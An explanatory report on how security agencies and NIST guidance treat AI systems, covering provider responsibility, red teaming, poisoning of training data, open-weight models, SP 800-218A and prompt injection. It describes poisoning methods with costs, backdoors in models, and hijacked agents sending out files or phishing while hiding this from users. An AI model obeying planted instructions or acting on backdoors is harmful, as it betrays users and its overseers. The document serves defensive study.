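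When a travel company sells a booking assistant built on another firm's language model, the firm that trained the model is a provider. The travel company is also a provider, even though it trained nothing, because the assistant carries its name. In its dealings with the model firm, it counts as a user.

The agencies say the provider of a component should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the chain, because those users usually can't see inside the component or judge its risks. The model firm should build in protections where it can and make the safest settings the default. Where it can't remove a risk, it should tell the travel company what risk the company and its customers are accepting, and how to use the model safely. The travel company should do the same for its own customers. It should also check the model firm's security before choosing it, and limit what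 the assistant can do with a customer's bookings.

This division is sensible and follows from the principle that the party best able to fix a flaw should fix it. Its weakness is the exception for risks that a provider can't remove. A model firm could meet the rule on prompt injection by warning the travel company about it, leaving the company with a risk that it can't remove either. CISA and its partners had criticised manufacturers for shipping hardening guides instead of safe products, but such a warning would give the customer even less than a hardening guide, which at least describes a fix.

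The agencies also left room for dispute over who is responsible. If a planted instruction makes the assistant reveal someone's itinerary, the model firm can blame the travel company for giving the assistant access to it, and the travel company can blame the model for following the instruction. The guidelines were aimed mainly at providers that use a hosted model or reach one through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. This describes the travel company better than the firm that trained its model. NIST made a clearer distinction in July 2024, when SP 800-218A separated model producers, system producers and acquirers.

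### Red teaming as software testing

The guidelines called for companies to test their systems by methods such as red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. In November 2024 Spring, by then CISA's deputy chief AI officer, and Divjot Singh Bawa, a strategic adviser there, argued in *AI Red Teaming* that this too was an old practice under a new name. They defined AI red teaming as a third-party safety and security evaluation. They classed it as part of AI testing, which is itself part of software testing, a practice engineers have been developing for more than four decades. They urged developers and evaluators to build on existing methods instead of inventing them again.

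They responded to three reasons people give for treating AI as a special case. One is that AI can hurt people as well as leak their data. They replied that other software can too, and gave the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. One flaw was a race condition, an error that appears only when operations happen in the wrong order and is therefore hard to reproduce.

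Another reason is that AI may fail in situations its developers did not foresee. Spring and Bawa pointed out that automatic brakes have to cope with wet roads and unexpected pedestrians whether or not they contain AI, and that engineers already know how to test for this.

The third reason is that AI is unpredictable. A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so testers often have to try many times before they see it misbehave. Spring and Bawa answered that all software is "fundamentally probabilistic". They cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. They also cited a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, where changing a byte or so of incoming data could give an attacker control of the machine.

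This last answer is the least convincing. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers can, and sometimes do, prove things about particular programs. The NGINX flaw was surprising, but it wasn't random in the way a language model's answers are. Engineers could find the faulty code, correct it, and check that the same data no longer triggered the flaw. A tester who sees a language model refuse a harmful request has learned less, because the request might succeed on the next attempt or with slightly different wording.

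Spring and Bawa accepted that AI needs its own tools and benchmarks, but denied that it needs a drastically different approach. This is reasonable advice on organising the work, since a company gains little from running two separate testing departments, but testers still need to know how many attempts are enough. CISA had a practical interest in the answer because its partners had begun asking it to test their language models for weaknesses.

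### Training data

An AI model learns its behaviour from data, so an attacker who can change the data can change the model. Attackers can also sometimes extract training data from a finished model, so Lai and Spring suggested in 2023 restricting access to a model as tightly as access to its data. A hospital that trained a chatbot on patient records, for example, would open the chatbot only to staff who were allowed to read those records.

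The NSA wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Most of its ten general practices are established ones, including encryption, access controls, secure deletion and digital signatures that show who changed a dataset. The agencies added that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input data.

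The parts on poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, are more specific to AI. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which developers download the images. Some of the domains have lapsed, so anyone can buy them and replace the images. Developers then train on images that the people who compiled the list never saw. The agencies reported that buying enough of a dataset to poison it effectively often costs about $1,000, and could cost as little as $60 for one called COYO-700M. An inexpensive remedy is for the dataset's compilers to publish a hash of each image and for developers to discard any download that doesn't match.

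Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can make a false edit just before a page is copied, so that the edit gets into the dataset before a volunteer removes it. The agencies cited an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggested copying pages in random order or freezing edits long enough to review them.

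Neither remedy works for text that a company collects from the open web, a major source for language models, because there is no verified original to compare with the download. The agencies suggested trusting a piece of data only if it appears on many separate sites, and advised organisations without the resources to check such data not to use it.

Few users of AI train a language model from scratch, so the most important advice for them concerns models they get from others. The agencies advised developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build, to give assurances about their data and certify that it contained nothing they knew to be compromised. They advised buyers to strongly consider requiring a formal certificate. But they admitted that filtering web-scale training data is still a research problem and that they couldn't prescribe precise methods. An honest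 developer can therefore easily sign a certificate that covers only known tampering, and the buyer learns little from it about tampering the developer missed. Evidence of how well the filters worked, which the agencies described as the ideal, would be more useful.

They also offered a rule of thumb that sudden change suggests an attack, while slow change suggests drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world moves away from the training data. This may help an organisation decide what to investigate first, but a patient attacker could make poisoning look like drift.

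### When "open source" AI is not open

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and share. Many AI developers call their models open source because anyone can download the weights. In 2024 Jack Cable, who helped run the pledge, and Aeva Black, who led CISA's work on open-source security, wrote the post *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons*. They preferred the term "open foundation models" because there was no agreed definition of open-source AI yet.

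Cable and Black supported releasing such models, and divided the possible harms by the intent of the person running the model. Some people want to do harm, for instance by attacking computers or making sexual images of people without their consent, and Cable and Black expected them to get round many of the protections developers build in. They thought the best defence against cyberattacks was to make the targeted software secure by design, which puts the duty on all software makers, not just AI companies.

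The person running the model doesn't want some other harms either, such as those caused by a flaw in a model that a power company uses. Protections inside the model are more useful in these cases because nobody is trying to remove them. Cable and Black wanted developers to train models in ways that outsiders can verify, or on public data, so that others can look for flaws and hidden behaviour. Developers who release weights without the data are responsible for ensuring that the model's outputs are safe and secure, since users can do little to check. Cable and Black also asked websites that distribute models to follow the security principles CISA had helped write for sites that distribute code.

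On 30 July 2026 CISA returned to the question in a guide for federal agencies, *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices*. The guide followed an order by President Joe Biden that Trump later amended, according to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*. CISA considered open-source software no more or less risky than other software, and saw its advantage as letting agencies inspect it themselves. *Open source code just as secure as proprietary software* describes four things agencies should examine: the code, the community that maintains it, how that community runs the project, and whether the default settings are safe.

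A language model can fail this kind of inspection even when its weights are public. A reviewer can find a mistake by reading source code, but can learn very little from billions of weights. The model's behaviour depends largely on its training data, which an open-source licence doesn't oblige the developer to publish. *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies* (Jamison, 2026) reports that CISA advised agencies to class an AI system as open source for risk purposes only if they can verify that its key components, including the training data, are open to view. Otherwise, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*, they should treat it as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and manage its risks more strictly.

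The facts about openness had hardly changed since 2024, but CISA was now addressing the buyer. Cable and Black had told developers that withholding data brought extra responsibility. The 2026 guide gives agencies a way to act if developers don't accept that responsibility. This may be more effective, since an agency can refuse to install a model. Black, who had left CISA by then, praised the guide in CyberScoop, especially its advice on the risks of running unverifiable models on sensitive networks.

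The same reasoning should make agencies cautious about closed models. A company that sells access to a model over the internet may not disclose the model's weights or training data, so an agency that uses the model has even less to inspect.

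## What does NIST ask of those who build language models?

NIST asks companies that build language models to follow the same secure development practices as other software makers, and to extend them to weights, training data and training systems. It published these additions in July 2024 as SP 800-218A, a supplement to its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). SP 800-218A gives the most detail on protecting a model from theft and tampering, and very little on how well the finished model should resist attack.

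### Origin and scope

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered NIST, in Executive Order 14110, to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content that resembles what it learned from. A dual-use foundation model is a large general model that could seriously threaten security or public safety, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or deceiving the people meant to control it. The order's definition covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters (mostly weights), and it applies even if the developer has added safeguards. A chatbot built on a smaller model is still generative AI, so the companion covers it.

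Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) carried out the instruction in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Four of the six worked at NIST and one was a private consultant. The sixth, Martin Stanley, worked at CISA, so the agency that ran the secure-by-design campaign also helped write the practices.

The supplement covers model development, from finding data through training and evaluation to building the model into other software. It leaves out most of the wider management of data. It also doesn't cover running the finished system, which NIST has since addressed in its control overlays and Cyber AI Profile. The supplement deals only with cybersecurity and refers readers to other NIST documents for privacy, intellectual property and bias.

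Biden's order defined dual-use models by the harm they could do to the public, but NIST's supplement is mainly about attacks on a model and the software around it. A producer could therefore complete every task in the supplement without testing whether its model helps people make weapons, or considering whether to release the model at all.

Booth and colleagues released a draft on 29 April 2024, took comments until 2 June and published the final version on 26 July. They thanked the public for numerous comments, but the final version, unlike the SSDF, has no change log, so readers can't tell from it which comments led to changes.

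NIST's guidance is for three groups. Model producers develop their own models, system producers build software that uses a model, and acquirers buy a product or service that includes AI. A company can belong to more than one group.

### How a row works

Nearly all of the supplement's advice is in one table, organised by the SSDF's four groups, with a row for each task. The row for PO.1.2 is a good example because it has every kind of entry.

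| Part of the row | What it contains for PO.1.2 |
|---|---|
| Practice | PO.1: define security requirements for software development. |
| Task | Identify and document all the security requirements that the organisation's own software must meet, and keep them up to date. |
| Priority | High |
| Recommendation (R1) | Company policies should support all current security requirements for developing AI models. These may come from laws, contracts or standards. |
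| Consideration (C1) | Consider reusing or expanding the company's existing policy for classifying data. |
| Note (N1) | Documentation can take the form of data, model and system cards. |
| References | Related parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. |

A recommendation is something a company should do, a consideration is something it should think about doing, and a note only gives information. Each entry has its own number, so a contract can refer to PO.1.2.R1 without the rest of its row. A model card is a short document that typically describes what a model is for, how its producer trained it and where it performs badly.

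The priorities are suggestions, and NIST expects companies to set their own. It rated 21 of the 48 tasks High, which it defines as critically important compared with other tasks, so the ratings give a small company only limited help in deciding where to start.

Of the 48 tasks, 42 come from the SSDF, a few with changed wording. The six new ones cover monitoring the development environment, protecting data, protecting weights, checking data for tampering, tracking where data came from, and training and testing with examples of attacks. NIST added no AI-specific advice for ten of the tasks.

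### A help-desk assistant

Suppose a firm of 30 people wants to sell an assistant that answers office workers' questions about their computers. It downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose producer has published the weights. It then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here 40,000 old support tickets. A university buys the assistant for its staff.

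The company that trained the original model is the model producer, the firm is the system producer and the university is the acquirer. But NIST counts fine-tuning as model development, so the firm should also carry out the model producer's tasks for everything it changes.

#### Preparing the firm

The first group of tasks covers people, tools and workplaces. The firm should define security duties for its data scientists and the staff who run its models, and train them in how people attack models. It should automate as much of the security work as it can. It should also tell its suppliers of commercial components its requirements for secure model development.

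That last task doesn't help much with the open-weight model. NIST worded it for third parties that provide commercial components, but the firm only downloaded the model, and the producer may never learn that the firm exists.

The firm should separate the systems it uses for development, training and testing, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others. NIST added model training to the SSDF's examples of environments that need protection. It also advised companies to keep sensitive data only in approved places and to check continuously for passwords and other secrets stored in plain text. This matters a great deal for the help desk, because people often paste passwords into support tickets.

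In Task PO.5.3, which is new and high priority, NIST asks companies to monitor the development environment continuously. An attacker who tampers with ordinary software usually has to change code, which a reviewer may notice, but one who slips extra tickets into the training data changes no code. NIST asks for alerts when activity passes a risk threshold and lets each company set that threshold. The firm might set an alert for a training run that reads an unapproved file, or for someone copying all the weights at three in the morning.

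#### Protecting weights and data

The supplement extends the SSDF's practice on protecting code to cover data as well. Its advice on model weights is among the strictest it contains. NIST says companies should allow only indirect access to the weights, for instance through a program that passes questions to the model and returns its answers without giving access to the file itself. They should consider preventing all human access. They should also keep weights separate from training data and choose further protections in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, approval by more than one person, or computers with no network connection.

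The help desk firm needs different protections for its original and fine-tuned weights. Anyone can download the original weights, so keeping them secret would be pointless, but the firm still has to make sure that nobody has altered its copy. It should protect the fine-tuned weights from theft as well as tampering, because they are its own product and may have absorbed private details from the tickets. Booth and colleagues recommend that companies monitor the integrity of weights for all models, but their confidentiality only for closed models.

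NIST also recommends storing reward models separately. A reward model scores the main model's answers during training, which then pushes the main model towards high-scoring answers. Someone who altered the scores could train bad behaviour into the main model without directly changing its weights. A firm that only fine-tunes on tickets may not have a reward model, in which case it can skip this recommendation.

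The supplement also recommends that a company provide hashes or digital signatures for its models and track each model's origin and derivatives. If the company trained a model on sensitive data, it should consider whether to limit the model to people who already have access to that data. Lai and Spring suggested much the same in 2023.

That recommendation could disrupt the firm's business plan. If the 40,000 tickets came from an earlier customer, the people at the university have no right to read them. The firm would have to remove sensitive details before training, get tickets it may share, or train a separate model for each customer. Discovering this before training would cost the firm much less than discovering it after the sale.

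#### Checking the data and building the product

The main addition to the third group is a new practice, PW.3, for checking data before a company uses it to train, test or fine-tune a model. NIST gave high priority to looking for poisoning and tampering. It also included checks for bias and homogeneity, although it says elsewhere that the supplement addresses only cybersecurity.

Suppose an attacker had sent the earlier customer 300 fake tickets about a broken connection, each with a polite reply that says to fix it by installing a program from the attacker's website. After fine-tuning on these tickets, the assistant might give the same advice to the university's staff. The firm could catch this by checking for unusually common links or many tickets from one account. NIST lists anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking among the possible methods and suggests that a person also review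 the data.

The firm should also record where its data came from and which data has no known origin. It can do this for its own tickets. For the data used to train the original model, it has to rely on what the producer has published. NIST only asks producers to consider disclosing where that data came from, so the firm may have to record the origin as "unknown".

Before using the downloaded model, the firm should check its integrity and origin, scan it and test it thoroughly. NIST rated this task High, along with scanning models for malware and backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model, such as revealing private data whenever a certain phrase appears. A scanner can find known malware in a model file much more easily than a backdoor in the weights. Booth and colleagues warned that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly.

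NIST listed choosing a safe file format only as a low-priority consideration, whereas the first of CISA's four demands in 2023 concerned hidden code in model files. NIST did give high priority to scans that should catch some of the same code, so the two agencies differ less than these rankings suggest. A format that can't carry code is still better protection, because it removes the problem, while a scanner may miss something.

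The firm should next work out how someone might attack the product. NIST's list of threats includes poisoned data, stolen weights, harmful content in inputs and outputs, and prompts that overload the system. NIST also advises companies to consider checking that a model doesn't make significant security decisions without a human involved. An assistant that only explains how to reset a password is fairly harmless, but one that can reset it has to decide whether the person asking is really the professor who owns the account. The firm should probably leave that decision to a member of staff.

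The firm should also log, analyse and validate inputs and outputs, and clean or drop the ones that cause trouble. If the assistant's answer contains computer code, the web page that shows the answer should treat the code as text and not run it. This is good practice for any website, and the firm can largely handle it with ordinary software. But NIST doesn't explain how to recognise a troublesome instruction that an attacker has written in plain English.

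Testing can include red teaming and deliberate attacks, and the firm should test again whenever it retrains the model or adds a source of data. NIST also tightened the SSDF's design review task. The SSDF lets a company have its design reviewed by a qualified person who didn't work on it, by automated tools, or by both, but the supplement calls for both. A firm of 30 people may have to hire a reviewer.

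The group ends with secure default settings, where NIST added no recommendations for AI. That gap is surprising, given how much weight CISA puts on secure defaults. The firm would have to work out from the general rule whether it is safe for the assistant, by default, to have access to the university's files, keep conversations, or run tools without asking.

#### When there is no line to fix

Suppose that a month after the sale, a lecturer asks the assistant for a sample support ticket, and it prints a real password from the training data. The firm can't patch this as it would an ordinary program, because the password's effect is spread across many weights, mixed with that of everything else the model learned.

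The firm should start by having the password's owner change it, which requires no knowledge of AI. It could also add a filter that blocks anything resembling a password, though it may miss some. To remove the cause, the firm would have to clean the tickets and fine-tune the original model again. NIST tells companies to consider the time and expense of rebuilding a model when planning their response. They should decide in advance when they would stop using a model or return to an earlier version, and consider being ready to switch it off at any time and carry on by other means. The university, for example, might offer a phone line answered by a person.

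Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version doesn't have the same flaw. If every version was trained on the same tickets, the firm may have to withdraw them all.

To trace the cause of the leak, the firm needs the tickets it trained on. Booth and colleagues noted that reviewing training data afterwards can help find some root causes, but they only asked companies to consider storing it. A firm that deleted its data to save space could struggle to explain the leak. Keeping the data is also risky, because the archive would be full of other people's passwords unless the firm removed them.

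The SSDF also has a task for eradicating whole classes of vulnerability, a central aim of secure by design. NIST added nothing to this task for AI. The firm could still apply it to the leaked password by removing every secret from every training set, which would prevent this kind of leak roughly as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The supplement has no comparable remedy for prompt injection.

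### Who does what, and how a buyer could tell

NIST said that its three kinds of readers would probably share responsibility for the tasks, but it didn't assign them one by one. It said an acquirer can make an agreement on who performs each task and how each party will attest to it. The table below shows one reasonable division for the help desk, with evidence that a careful buyer might ask for.

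| Work | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check the original training data and protect the original weights (PW.3.1, PS.1.3) | Model producer | A description of data sources and checks, including sources of unknown origin |
| Let others verify the original model (PS.2.1) | Model producer | A signed hash of the weights |
| Check the downloaded model (PW.4.4) | Firm | A record that the hash matched, scan reports, and test results from before fine-tuning |
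| Check and clean the tickets (PW.3.1, PW.3.2) | Firm | A log of what it removed and why, and a record of where the tickets came from |
| Guard the fine-tuned weights and watch the training systems (PS.1.3, PO.5.3) | Firm | A list of who has access, and examples of alerts with the response to each |
| Test the finished model, and test again after retraining (PW.8.2) | Firm | Dated results showing the attacks tried, the number of attempts and how many succeeded |
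| Set security requirements before buying | University | The requirements in the signed contract |
| Report and investigate problems (RV.1.1) | University reports, firm investigates | A log of reports with dates and outcomes |
| Decide when to withdraw the model or go back to an earlier version (RV.2.2) | Firm, with the university planning how to work without it | Written criteria, and a record of a rehearsal |

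The firm's tools can produce much of this evidence while the firm works. The SSDF calls such records artifacts, and for AI, NIST gives the example of attestations about the integrity and origin of training data. Such evidence is more useful than a general promise, although the university would need somebody who can interpret it.

Buyers can also use the supplement to ask companies what their secure practices don't cover. Booth and colleagues acknowledged that companies can't fully track how a model's final weights came about, because training and fine-tuning produce them from a great deal of data and processing. They recommended that companies apply secure practices as far as they can and document the gaps. That list of gaps might be the most useful part of the file for the university.

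The arrangement is weakest between the model producer and the firm. An agreement works when two parties negotiate, but the firm probably accepted a standard licence when it downloaded the free model, and such licences commonly disclaim any warranty. The producer owes the firm little beyond what it chose to publish, so the firm bears most of the risk of using the model. If the original model turns out to have a backdoor, the university will turn to the firm, which may have no recourse of its own.

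Neither the 2023 guidelines nor the supplement makes clear who is responsible when a model follows a planted instruction. If the assistant obeys one hidden in a ticket, the original model may already have been vulnerable, or fine-tuning may have made it more so. The firm can find out by trying the same attacks on the original and fine-tuned models, so it should keep its test results from before fine-tuning. If the attacks succeed equally often on both, fine-tuning probably didn't make the model more vulnerable, though the firm still chose the model and sold the product.

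The university's responsibility grows when it starts using the assistant. The supplement doesn't cover operation, so none of its tasks directly addresses a decision by the university to connect the assistant to its staff records against the firm's advice. The contract should therefore specify which systems the university may connect to the assistant.

### After the order was revoked

President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the supplement. The supplement's stated legal authority is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which makes NIST responsible for information security standards and guidelines, so it didn't need the order to remain in force as guidance. Private companies can still use it voluntarily. Other rules determine whether federal buyers can demand attestations from suppliers.

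In January 2025, NIST (2025) still described the supplement on its SSDF page as supporting the order and mentioned the January 2024 workshop. By April 2026, NIST had removed both mentions, though its *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page still listed the supplement. That month, the catalogue entry for Booth and colleagues on NIST's website still named the order.

The supplement's definitions also draw on the order. NIST defined model producers by reference to it and copied its definition of a dual-use foundation model into the glossary. Readers can still use these definitions, although the government has since dropped the policy they came from.

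### The revision of the SSDF

NIST is also revising the SSDF. In June 2025 Trump ordered it, in Executive Order 14306, to add practices and examples for developing and delivering software securely and reliably. NIST published a draft of version 1.2 on 17 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to finish by 31 March but seems to have missed that date. Its SSDF page, updated on 13 April, still listed version 1.1 as final, and an April copy of its SSDF news list showed nothing newer than the December draft.

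*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) added two practices, neither written for AI. Under PO.6, which covers continuous improvement, companies would update their development systems as threats change, look for tools and languages that prevent errors, and review old decisions about vulnerabilities. Under PS.4, which covers reliable updates, they would test releases thoroughly, send them out in stages, and let customers go back to an earlier version and, preferably, choose when to update.

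Under PS.4, the firm could give the university a preview of each new version, as the 2023 guidelines also advised. The computing department might try it for two weeks before anyone else gets it. The draft also advises companies to prevent unauthorised returns to vulnerable versions, since an attacker could bring back an old flaw by reinstalling the old software.

Otherwise the draft contains nothing specific to AI models. Its change log records no AI additions, and the practice on protecting code still covers only code. Without the supplement, version 1.2 has no task that mentions weights or training data. A firm building models could still apply the general tasks, because NIST says the SSDF suits any type of software development.

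The two documents also use the number PW.3 for different things. In the SSDF, PW.3 once covered checking other companies' software, but NIST retired the number when it moved that work elsewhere. In the supplement, NIST reused it for checking training data. The draft of version 1.2 still shows the retired meaning, so a contract that requires PW.3.1 should specify the document. NIST will also have to decide how the supplement, which it wrote for version 1.1, fits with the new practices.

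Shostack + Friends Blog's *NIST 800-218 revision* recommends that NIST frame version 1.2 around software security issues instead of vulnerabilities. This makes sense for language models. If a caller persuades the assistant to reveal how the university checks identities, the firm has a security problem, but its engineers may look for a bug and find none. In the draft's introduction, Booth and colleagues already define vulnerabilities broadly enough to include weak settings and mistaken assumptions about trust, though a reader who skips the introduction could easily miss that.

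### The trouble with leaving the method open

NIST calls the SSDF's practices outcome-based because it leaves the method to each company. Its examples are optional, and each company should define terms such as "well-secured" and "qualified person" for itself. In the supplement, NIST expects companies to adapt its recommendations and omit those that don't apply.

A company can therefore follow the guidance and still sell a weak product. Suppose the help-desk firm tries 50 prompt-injection attacks and 20 succeed. It records the results, notes some possible fixes, decides that the risk is acceptable and releases the assistant. A competitor tries 5,000 attacks and delays its launch for three months to limit what a successful attack can do. Both companies have performed PW.8.2, the task of designing tests, running them and recording the problems and recommended fixes. The first company can also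 claim to have planned its response to the risk, because the SSDF lists accepting a risk as an example of a response.

The word "outcome" is also a little misleading. Many of the tasks are activities, such as testing a model or keeping records, and a company can do all of them without reaching any particular level of security. A stricter outcome would limit how often a standard set of attacks may succeed against the assistant, but the supplement sets no such limits.

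NIST has good reasons for keeping its practices high-level, though. In the SSDF draft, Booth and colleagues argue that such practices suit every kind of organisation and fit into existing ways of working, so a company with good methods can keep them. NIST also wants companies to weigh cost and feasibility, and to put more effort where the risk is greater.

The argument is stronger for language models than for most software. Keeping weights on a computer with no network connection might suit a company that fears theft by a foreign government, but it would waste money for an unaltered copy of a model that anyone can download. An assistant that only explains how to connect a printer needs less testing than one that can change passwords. Booth and colleagues described AI development as more of an art than an exact science. If NIST had made a particular test compulsory in July 2024, that test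 could well have missed attacks that people invented later, and companies might have trained their models to pass it and neglected everything else.

These are good reasons not to prescribe a method, but weaker reasons to say so little about measurement. NIST could leave companies free to choose their tests and still recommend that they tell buyers which attacks they tried, how many times, and how often the attacks worked. The university could then tell whether a company had made 50 attempts or 5,000. Companies might object that such figures help attackers or are hard to compare, and the second objection is fair, since an easy test produces a good score. But buyers would still be better off with these details, which can reveal that a test was easy, than with only a statement that testing took place.

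NIST is doing some work to fill in the missing detail. Booth and colleagues said it was considering adding examples to the supplement to show how a company might carry out each task. NIST (2025) also began SP 1800-44, a guide to secure development meant to show how companies can apply SSDF practices. The first draft volume, open for comment until September 2025, gave only an overview, with specific instructions due later. Industries can also write their own versions of the SSDF, with tighter expectations for a particular kind of product, but as of April 2026 NIST stated on its SSDF page that it knew of none from outside the institute.

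CIS and SAFECode (2026), a security non-profit and a software industry group, have gone further on evidence. The new edition of their guide to assessing software security, released in July 2026 and based on the SSDF, now includes advice on applications that contain AI. The guide matches practices to records that a developer can show to a customer or an assessor, which should make it harder for a company to claim work it hasn't done. An assessor could still find perfect records of those 50 attacks, so the university should put its own limit on successful attacks in the contract and have someone other than the firm run the test.

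## Where does a language model stop behaving like ordinary software?

A language model stops behaving like ordinary software when it reads text from an untrusted source. An ordinary program can keep such text strictly separate from its owner's commands, but a language model can't do this reliably. The strongest tool in secure by design is a design choice that removes a whole class of vulnerabilities, but nobody has found one that removes prompt injection from a model.

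### Why there is no parameterised query for prompts

A parameterised query stops SQL injection because the database fixes what the command does before it processes the user's input. In a clinic's search for patients by surname, the database can only compare the input with the surnames it holds. The programmer doesn't have to foresee particular attacks or test the form with thousands of malicious inputs.

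A language model receives instructions and documents as one sequence and predicts what comes next from all of it, without first fixing which part is the command. A developer can label a document as data, but the model processes the labels as part of the same sequence. Training makes the model more likely to follow the system prompt than an instruction in a document, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

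The best-known statement of this difference is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's NCSC published in December 2025. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, says that many security specialists who know web applications assume the two kinds of injection are alike. He considers the comparison dangerous because it encourages people to expect the same kind of cure. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that they can't fix a language model in the same way, and that a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do without one.

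CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI, takes a slightly different view. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* treats the attack as the latest form of an old problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The NCSC agrees about the cause but argues that the old remedy, enforcing that separation, isn't available inside current models. This is convincing, though it doesn't prove that a model with separate channels is impossible, and David C says only that the problem may never be fully mitigated.

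In its August 2026 review, CISA still listed SQL injection among the main causes of real break-ins, so he is too optimistic in saying that it is now rare in websites after a decade of breaches. Even a complete remedy works only where programmers use it, and prompt injection doesn't have one yet.

### What NIST says can be mitigated

NIST's standard definitions are in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The latest edition appears to be from March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection by who carries out the attack.

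In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user, who types instructions meant to override those of the application's developer. For example, a customer might try to make a travel assistant reveal its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who doesn't use the system but controls something it will read, such as a web page or an email. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to make the recruiter's model approve it.

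Indirect prompt injection matters more for secure by design, because the victim is often a customer who has done nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues sort the harm into three types: the attacker may stop the system from working, make it give false answers or take harmful actions, or extract private information. An email assistant could also spread the attack by sending the same malicious message to everyone in its owner's address book.

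The taxonomy lists many defences and is frank about their limits.

| Problem | What can help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces training data at its source | Checking downloads against published hashes | Poisoned samples are very hard to find in a large collection |
| A third party supplies a model with a backdoor | Scanning the files, and treating the model as an untrusted component | The backdoor can survive fine-tuning and further safety training |
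| Direct prompt injection | Safety training, filters, monitoring and limits on queries | Models of that generation were still highly vulnerable |
| Indirect prompt injection | Training a model to rank its sources of instructions, detecting attacks, and marking outside text as data | No full protection against every technique |

The first remedy in the table most resembles ordinary security, since a hash either matches or it doesn't. The others mostly reduce the chance of an attack succeeding. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting inputs designed to fool a classifier is as hard as classifying them correctly. They also note that machine learning lacks provably secure algorithms for many tasks. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as specified, might one day provide guarantees, but engineers would first have to make it work on very large models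 at an acceptable cost.

They warn that new defences often look powerful until somebody attacks them in a way their inventors didn't expect. They advise assuming that a model exposed to hostile text will sometimes produce hostile output, and designing the rest of the system accordingly. In its AI supplement to the SSDF, published eight months earlier, NIST tells companies to validate a model's inputs and outputs but puts much less emphasis on this assumption.

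### How often the attacks work

In January 2025 NIST's centre, then still the AI Safety Institute, published a study of agent hijacking, its name for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. The centre used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each test, an agent working on a legitimate task came across data containing an instruction to do something else. The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was among the models most resistant to such attacks.

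The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from Britain's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings. CAISI concluded that evaluators have to adapt their attacks to each new system, as real attackers do.

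The staff added more damaging tasks, including running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied. The staff warned against relying on averages, which give sending one harmless email the same weight as stealing a company's files.

Models have since become harder to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user in its final reply. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. The rate was 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Every model failed at least sometimes,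 and attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

These percentages don't measure the danger in ordinary use. Contestants had a large advantage because they could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but many of the failed attempts came from people who were still learning. The rankings are more useful, because a buyer can't assume that a more capable model is safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link, not statistically significant, between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. CAISI's account of the competition, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, likewise suggests that users compare models' security before choosing one for an agent.

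Academic tests from the second half of 2026 include newer models, and attacks still get through:

- *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark of 19 models, found that attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average. The worst rate was 41.9%, for a preview of Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.
- *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of DeepSeek's agent software. About 5.6% ended in complete success for the attacker.
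- *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) concerns models that write compliance documents from source material in which an attacker has planted instructions. Attacks worked 10.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% on the much older GPT-4o, and more than 80% on three small open-weight models.

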